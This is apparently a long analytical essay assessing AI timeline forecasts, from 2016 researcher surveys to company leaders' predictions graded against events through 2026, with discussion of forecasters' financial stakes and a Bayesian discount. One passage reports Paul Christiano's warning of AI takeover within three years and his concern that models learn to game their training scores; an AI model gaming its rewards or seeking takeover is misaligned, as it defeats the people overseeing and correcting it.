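People trying to build general AI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, suggests three possible reasons: optimism bias, selection and better knowledge. She found that all three would produce similar-looking data, so the gap does not measure bias. None of the dates in the table has passed, and progress since then has made 2033 look more plausible.

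The sample is also small and lopsided. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of the 65 forecasts to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's series of interviews. The original collectors sometimes recorded only one side of a disagreement. They listed Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not the opposing forecast by Mitchell Kapor, who bet against him. People who expect AI soon also have more reason to write about it. AI Impacts (2015) compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that such effects made the median date less than a decade too early.

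### Surveys of researchers, 2016 to 2022

Surveys reduce this problem because they include people who would not have volunteered a date. In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences responded to one such survey. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a second, conducted in 2019, which contacted 2,652 such researchers and used forecasts from 296 of them. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2058 in the first survey and by 2060 in the second. A third survey, in 2022, also gave about 2060.

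This agreement makes the date look more certain than it was. In 2019, people asked for the year matching a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked for the probability by a given year. In 2016, researchers gave a date about 75 years later when asked about automating every job instead of every task. People who answered may also have differed from those who didn't. A reader of *2022 AI expert survey results* asked whether the logo of the Singularity Institute, by then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had attracted a particular kind of respondent, but nobody had the data to settle it.

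The surveys also covered specific milestones, some of which have now happened.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | 2024 | 2021, OpenAI's Codex |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025, when a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on an exam where the best human score was 90 |

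The error was largest for the hardest of the three, which took 9 years rather than the predicted 34. Some other milestones came late. The respondents expected a program to beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds by 2019, but people were still winning that year.

Forecasters outside the field also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how AI would score on a set of difficult school mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected about 13%, but the best system scored 50%. They could win prize money for accuracy and had nothing to gain from AI progress, yet they made a large error within a year.

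Simon and Minsky expected advances within one or two decades that took much longer, but many less committed forecasters after 2016 underestimated how quickly AI would progress. The surveyed researchers had some stake, since their careers depended on interest in AI, but they weren't using their answers to raise money. Correcting only for promoters' optimism would have worked well in 1970 but badly in 2016.

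Researchers revised their forecasts unevenly. Between 2016 and 2019, their median date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while their date for human-level AI barely changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the date for human-level AI was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

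## AI company forecasts since 2023, checked against events

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the heads of AI companies became the most widely quoted forecasters of AI. They include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. All four have attached dates to their forecasts, and some of those dates have passed.

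### The leaders' forecasts

The deadlines below are the latest that the wording allows.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years AI could seem like "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Roughly right, though he named no test |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
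| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days" | None | Too vague to score |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials "by the end of the year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
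| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | Progress towards human-level AI over "five to 10 years" | March 2035 | Open, and vague |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Right |
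| Altman, October 2025 | "An automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI alone |
| Altman, October 2025 | "A true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | March 2028 | Open |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI "able to do anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |

Seven of these forecasts have a result or should have one by now. Two were right, three were wrong, one was too vague to score, and OpenAI is the only judge of the seventh. They are a poor sample for estimating a success rate, because people remember the boldest forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard from an anonymous website, has the same weakness because it logs the "loudest" predictions. By September 2026, it had counted one success among five settled forecasts. It marks Altman's forecast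 about agents as missed, but Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, and he didn't define a material change in output.

The verdict on Amodei's forecast about code depends heavily on its wording. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of forecasts with verdicts, includes it among those that came due that year. He was talking about code in general, and AI was not writing 90% of the world's code by September 2025. That October he said the forecast had already come true inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) cites a firmer figure from a securities filing, in which Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month. Claude may have passed 90% earlier, but September 2026 was 18 months after the forecast instead of six, and Anthropic is probably one of the most automated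 software companies in the world. The figure also doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, because engineers still direct Claude and review what it writes.

OpenAI set its own goal for a research intern, decided what would count, and announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the goal. It later published figures that help outsiders judge this claim in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A human intern with that record would be useful, so the announcement was reasonable, but neither "intern" nor "a true automated AI researcher" has an agreed meaning. Altman had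 presented both as goals and warned that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach them.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares Musk's forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026 and concludes that Musk simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus offered a million-dollar bet against each forecast, and Musk did not reply. At Davos in January 2026, Musk gave the end of that year as a possible date and 2027 as the latest. His predicted date was 20 months away in April 2024 and still 16 months away in August 2026, 28 months later. However, the 2026 forecast may be bolder than the 2024 one, because doing everything digital at a superhuman level is arguably harder than being smarter than any one person.

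Hassabis has usually forecast later dates, so fewer of his forecasts can be checked yet. His one clear miss was about Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company he also runs. In January 2026, when no trial had begun, he moved the date for its first clinical trials to the end of that year.

Amodei's broadest forecasts are close to their deadlines. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes his remark at Davos about AI that is better than almost all humans. Anthropic made a similar forecast in its written advice to the White House in March 2025. It defined powerful AI partly as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines", including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains why its author, who knew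 of no other AI company with an official forecast of this kind, doubted the date. By late 2026 AI had arguably met the standard in mathematics, but the forecast requires it to do so in most disciplines.

Others in the AI industry have sometimes been more optimistic than Altman. His estimate of "a few thousand days" from September 2024 could mean 2030 or 2035. Marcus quotes him as saying in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought superintelligence was near, but that now it "may happen".

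### Todd's scoring

These four men's forecasts need to be compared with other people's over the same period. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

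Todd began with his own March 2025 article, which gave rough figures for the end of 2026. He added forecasts from a panel he joined that August, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict. He also used surveys and other published forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
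| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
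| AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

On the first two measures, Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further off. The largest error was about mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences answered the December 2024 survey, and their median date was about 28 years too late. Todd also did badly, giving only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. One optimist, who posts online as Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which was also wrong, but by only nine months.

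Todd writes that anyone who assumed company leaders' six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have "done pretty well". That means multiplying their forecast times by one to three, and Amodei's forecast about code is at the top of that range. Cisler's schedule for Fermi 1 was off by a factor of 2.6, about as bad as the worst of the AI forecasts. But Fermi 1 produced little of use once it started, whereas the AI systems that arrived late sold well.

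Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, and his 2025 article argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype, so finding that the companies were nearly right helps his case. He also chose which forecasts to include, and several concern benchmarks, which AI companies try hard to beat. In his favour, he published his own errors, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that is probably too high. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

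Eighteen months is a short period, and AI progress sped up during it. When progress speeds up, whoever expected the most progress looks most accurate, whether their reasons were good or bad. The AEC's forecasts also looked too cautious during the reactor boom of the 1960s, and its next forecasts were far too high.

Forecasters also did better on some questions than Todd's list suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked a survey that asked people to predict 2025 benchmark scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median was badly wrong only on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The respondents were volunteers who probably follow AI closely, and they were predicting less than a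 year ahead.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 offers a fairer comparison, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease answered 172 questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 that now have answers.

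AI surprised both groups. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover test scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
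| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The errors went the other way on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

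The specialists were more hopeful than the superforecasters about both technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. These results fit the idea that people close to a technology lean towards optimism whether or not it is about to succeed. They don't show that money is the reason, and the tournament had no separate group of company leaders.

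The Institute also found no link between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about whether AI or anything else would cause a catastrophe by 2100. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore little help in deciding whose long-term forecast to trust.

### What different groups expect now

The newest forecasts differ enormously, partly because people are forecasting different things.

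| Group | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 |
| US adults | August 2026 | 39% expect the same |
| AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April to May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at desk work by 2050, if it comes this century |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April to May 2026 | The same by 2047, with the same condition |
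| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35 to 65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | "High risk" of an AI takeover within three years |

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that Anthropic conducted of its own staff. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while Americans with jobs expected 28%. In Anthropic's economic model, the median employee's beliefs implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%.

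Staff have more to gain than the public from AI's success, but they also use it differently. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of staff. Both groups saw much the same link between AI doing more of their own work and rising unemployment. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the economy. That is plausible, but the staff who own shares also see the newest models, so the survey can't separate the influence of financial interest from that of experience. Programmers at other companies who use AI just as heavily would make a better comparison group.

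The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* considered a much harder milestone: AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their desk tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Multiplying these gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

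The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything within 14 months. The panel's experts gave an easier milestone a chance of about 20% within 13 years, and differences in wording don't explain the gap.

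Timing explains some of it. The panel answered in the spring, before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem, and its forecasts were already falling behind events. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. A new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

The AI Futures Project has also changed its forecasts a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecast dates. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Even the project's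 most aggressive model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance by November. A group that revises its forecasts this much in three months is paying attention to evidence, but its next revision could be just as large in the other direction.

Their record so far is better than most. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario was therefore too fast, by roughly the margin Todd found for company leaders, but its revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

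*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers the best evidence against very short timelines. Forecasters often extend a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete in tests. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared this trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real research tasks inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extended trend predicted tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's systems could complete and 41 times as long as Google's could. The task lengths predicted by the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times what either company's systems could complete. Some gap was to be expected, because real work is messier than a test with clear instructions and automatic scoring. But the gap also widened between June and October, which is harder to reconcile with the arrival in 2027 of AI that can work as a researcher.

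Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) quotes him warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. A takeover by 2029 would require very capable AI by then, so his warning implies a short timeline. But he attached no number to "high", so three years without a takeover would not prove the warning wrong.

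### What the forecasters stand to gain

Company leaders have the most money at stake. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, covers its initial public offering, in which both the company and some existing shareholders will sell shares. Buyers will pay more for those shares if they expect AI to become more powerful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who worries about AI risk, counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing power. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if customers keep buying much more AI. Marcus says Musk's forecasts miss "invariably in the same self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction".

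Cisler also needed other people's money, but AI companies already have large revenues, so they need promises about the distant future less than he did. Their share prices still depend on them, however.

AI companies have mixed interests in regulation. A company leader who says that dangerous AI is close invites rules, and rules that a large company can afford to follow may keep smaller competitors out. But a pause would hurt the leading companies most. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is unwilling to slow down alone and wants most measures to slow down to apply across the industry. Forecasting imminent danger is consistent with that position, since the whole industry would then bear the burden.

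The AI Futures Project wants a pause, and short timelines make a pause seem urgent. They also bring its members readers, invitations and probably donations. But its members are not selling AI, and if their forecast failed conspicuously in 2027, it would damage the reputation they depend on. Since the companies want to build such AI and these critics want to stop them, agreement between the two is stronger evidence than agreement among promoters. The evidence still isn't independent, because Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and several of the project's new estimates rest on what Anthropic has published about its own automation. In the 1950s the AEC, the Atomic Industrial Forum and Detroit Edison shared data in the same way.

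Sceptics have interests as well. Marcus writes a newsletter whose readers expect him to find fault with the industry, though his offers to bet also give him a reason to be accurate. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as correct. He was wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of advance that came in 2026, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right even though he had a financial interest as an investor in AI companies.

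The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes a summary of when AI would overtake superforecasters and argues that the best answer is to combine people and AI. The company may be right about the summary, but it would lose business if AI forecast as well alone.

Employees also disagree with their employers. In May 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Amodei's company, Anthropic, saw no significant effect on the American labour market by July 2026 and expected none over the following year. McCrory was plainly not repeating a company line, although the two forecasts are compatible because Amodei's range runs to 2030.

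In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that people who expect superintelligence soon should not be dismissed as charlatans, because many are well informed and some have impressive forecasting records. He separates their claims about direction from their claims about speed and scale. The forecasts of 2023 to 2026 were mostly right about direction. Most of the remaining dispute is over speed, and a forecast that is a year or two too optimistic matters a great deal to an investor.

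In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that too few forecasts in the field have known results to tell who is reliable. They want the institutions that forecast AI to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. Independence is hard to achieve even for the reviewers, who used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft, while people directed the work and checked the facts.

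### Filings and interviews

If a company's registration statement for selling shares to the American public contains a serious falsehood or omits something important, buyers who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. Someone who sues over an interview generally has to prove intent or recklessness. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection for honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but it excluded initial public offerings.

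Anthropic's filing sounds different from its chief executive. Mowshowitz finds that the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". He thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions the risk to humanity's survival only briefly, and treats controlling AI as an ordinary technical matter. He also says the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that shows such a plan to investors and their lawyers probably believes it is feasible, but the plan doesn't commit it to a date.

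The filing contains 90 pages of warnings, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that they cover "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the company's dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects, because lawyers list everything that might go wrong to make the company harder to sue. Legal liability gives a company reason to be careful about promises, and also to warn investors of dangers whether or not they are likely.

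A document that investors can sue over is most useful for its statements about the past. Amodei risked no penalty if his remark in October 2025 that AI already wrote 90% of Anthropic's code was imprecise. The figure for September 2026 appears in a document that investors can sue over, so it deserves more trust, even though it also comes from the company.

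## What the breeder case implies for transformative AI

The argument from breeders to AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People with a stake in breeders forecast that breeders would dominate nuclear power.
2. They were wrong.
3. Their stake helps to explain why they were wrong.
4. People with a stake in AI who forecast transformative AI soon resemble them in the ways that matter.
5. So their forecasts deserve less weight than the same forecasts would from people with no stake.

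### Did the stake cause the error?

The AEC is a better example than Cisler of a promoter who forecast breeder dominance, since Cisler left no dated forecast of it. By 1974 the AEC was projecting more nuclear capacity than it thought American uranium could support without breeders, and its reactor budget depended on Congress believing such figures.

Forecasts of AI need deadlines, because a forecast without one is little use to anyone making plans. Without a deadline, an advocate can say that a forecast was early rather than wrong, as breeder advocates can about the forecasts of the 1950s.

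It is harder to show that the AEC's stake caused its error, because people without that stake made much of the same error. The government's 1977 forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 was 3.6 times too high, and even the ceiling that the breeder's four critics suggested was 2.6 times too high.

The best evidence that forecasters' stake in the breeder affected their forecasts comes from 1954, when the General Advisory Committee, which had less at stake, saw little hope that a fast breeder would soon be competitive. That is only one comparison, and the committee's other judgements were mixed. The breeder case therefore illustrates how a stake could distort forecasts but adds little evidence that it does. The share analysts who favoured their own banks' clients are much better evidence.

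### Where AI resembles the breeder

The argument depends only on reactors and language models sharing the features that decided what happened to breeders, so the fact that they have little else in common is not enough to reject the comparison.

One of those features was a lack of paying customers. In 1971 Fermi 1 produced electricity worth less than $200,000. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects a year's sales from recent ones, was $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Its ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. Customers who pay every month can judge the product for themselves without relying on its maker's forecasts.

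But sales don't yet cover the cost of development. Landymore reports that OpenAI's revenue had not grown in two months and was 20% below what the company had hoped for, and that its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November. Investors are therefore paying for part of the work because they believe forecasts, as taxpayers did with breeders. If investors stopped paying, the companies would have to slow down but would still have products that people buy.

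The size of this investment is some evidence that the industry believes its own forecasts, but Cisler's companies also risked their own money and were wrong. Sarma and colleagues rate capital spending as one of the more robust signals available, but point out that the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the forecasts. A company may also spend heavily because it fears that a competitor will build transformative AI first.

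Breeders also lost to a cheaper rival that did the same job. AI systems compete with people, ordinary software and cheaper AI. If a cheaper kind of AI displaced today's language models, OpenAI's investors could lose as much as the breeder's backers did, but society might change just as much. The AI forecasts that most resemble the Detroit companies' claim depend on one design. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world and cannot plan, and he has proposed a different design. But he too wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though perhaps much longer. Nuclear power came to supply about a fifth of American electricity without the reactor that the Detroit team had thought essential, and AI could likewise succeed by a route its present promoters do not expect.

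Breeders were worth building only if uranium became scarce, whereas AI is valuable because skilled work is already expensive, as employers can see from their payrolls. In this respect the case for AI is much stronger than the case for breeders was, because it doesn't depend on a forecast of scarcity.

The pace of AI progress, however, depends on supplies that could run short. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Even at fourfold a year, five more years would multiply it by about 1,000. Better chips could provide some of that increase, but the rest would take more chips, electricity and money. By one estimate, developers will run out of high-quality public text written by people between 2026 and 2032, though they can also train models on AI-generated text. The AEC assumed electricity demand would keep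 growing by more than 6% a year for half a century. Someone who extends the trend in AI training assumes much faster growth, though usually for far fewer years.

AI developers learn from mistakes much faster than reactor engineers could. Fermi 1 stood idle for almost four years because of one loose plate. In late 2025, four AI companies released major new models within 25 days. A bad idea in software may set developers back a few weeks, so steady improvement is easier to forecast. Chip factories, power stations and robots take longer to build and fix, so forecasts that depend on them deserve less confidence.

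Politics may matter more as AI needs more land and electricity. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, and sided against data centres on all but one (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, four towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and five banned all data centres. Voters worried about water, noise, land and the strain on local electricity supplies.

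A data centre developer can respond to a local ban by building elsewhere. Breeders were easier to stop, because one Senate vote could end Clinch River and one German state could keep Kalkar from opening. But opposition to data centres is no longer only local. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new ones, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after making the issue central to his campaign. A national moratorium would be a much bigger obstacle than dozens of town ordinances, and forecasts that assume uninterrupted construction don't account for one.

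### Capability and social change

EBR-I proved in 1953 that breeding worked, but seventy years later breeders still supply almost none of the world's electricity. AI forecasts often fail to separate what a machine can do from how much the world will change as a result. Sarma and colleagues divide that change into deployment in widely used products and measurable effects on society. Today's AI, unlike breeders, is widely deployed, but nobody has yet built the systems that the boldest forecasts describe.

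The delay between a capability and its effects can be long. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster because companies can deliver it over the internet, but AI researchers still expect a long delay. In the 2023 survey, they gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of all jobs being automated only by 2116. Part of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, because a machine that is better and cheaper at every task should leave few jobs for people.

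Programming offers the best evidence so far, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' output changed. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

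| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Developers also put more new apps into the main online stores, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review code, decide what to release and find users for it, and AI had not made them much faster at those jobs.

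They express this as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for too little of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage of production that depends equally on AI's work and human effort, this gives

output = (½ × AI work⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The equal weights are invented to keep the example simple. If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling AI's work raises output to 1.21. Increasing AI's work without limit raises output only to 1.26, because human effort stays at 1.

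That ceiling lasts only as long as people have to do the remaining work. If AI could also review and release software, output could rise suddenly and sharply. So small economic effects today are only weak evidence against large ones later. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

People in the industry may misjudge these effects even when sincere. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a reason to be careful with developers' impressions of their own speed.

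The breeder's advocates were right about the physics and wrong about costs, demand and the need for breeders. AI company leaders are likewise well placed to know what their next models will do, and their capability forecasts since 2023 have been only somewhat too optimistic. They have no comparable advantage in forecasting how fast hospitals, courts or building firms will change, so their predictions about society warrant more skepticism than their predictions about models.

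### Discounting a promoter's forecast

Bayes' rule shows how large such a discount might be. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The odds of the claim after hearing the evidence are

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that transformative AI is coming soon. A neutral expert would say "soon" 80% of the time if that were true and 20% if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Hearing the expert say "soon" raises the odds to 12 to 7, or 63%. A promoter would say "soon" 95% of the time if it were true, but also 70% if it were false. These inputs are all illustrative.

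| Evidence | Chance of hearing it if AI is coming soon | Chance of hearing it if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert says "soon" | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
| Neutral expert declines to say "soon" | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Promoter says "soon" | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 37% |
| Promoter declines to say "soon" | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 7% |

The promoter's forecast still raises the probability, from 30% to 37%. If promoters said "soon" whether or not it was true, their forecasts would carry no information and the probability would stay at 30%. It could fall below 30% only if promoters were more likely to say "soon" when it was false than when it was true, and a financial stake gives no reason to expect that. So someone who thinks "the companies say it's close, so it probably isn't" is making a mistake.

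A promoter who declines to say "soon" is more informative than one who says it, because declining goes against the promoter's interest. With these inputs, about six independent promoters would have to say "soon" to cancel out one who declined. Hassabis has usually given later dates than the heads of rival AI companies, which is a reason to take his dates seriously. But the 5% figure is probably too low for him, since he may be cautious by temperament or have a more demanding definition in mind.

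Agreement among several promoters should count for more than one promoter's forecast, but only if they reached their views separately. Five independent promoters saying "soon" would raise the probability from 30% to 66%, slightly more than one neutral expert would. If all five relied on the same evidence, the probability could rise to only 37%. AI companies compete, but like the breeder's promoters they share much of their evidence, because their leaders read the same research, hire one another's employees and watch the same tests.

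The discount should also apply only to claims that a reader has to take on trust. EBR-I's breeding ratio of about 1 was correct even though breeder enthusiasts measured it. Similarly, anyone can check a mathematical proof from an AI company, and a stake in the company does not make the proof less valid.

### How much one failure adds

For promoters, the most important figure is the 70% chance that they would say "soon" even if it were false. The breeder case is a reason to raise this figure a little. If someone put it at 65% before learning about breeders and 70% afterwards, then after hearing a promoter say "soon" they would give the forecast a 37% chance of being true instead of 39%. The AI leaders' fairly good record since 2023 is a reason to lower the figure. At 50%, the same forecast would have a 45% chance of being true.

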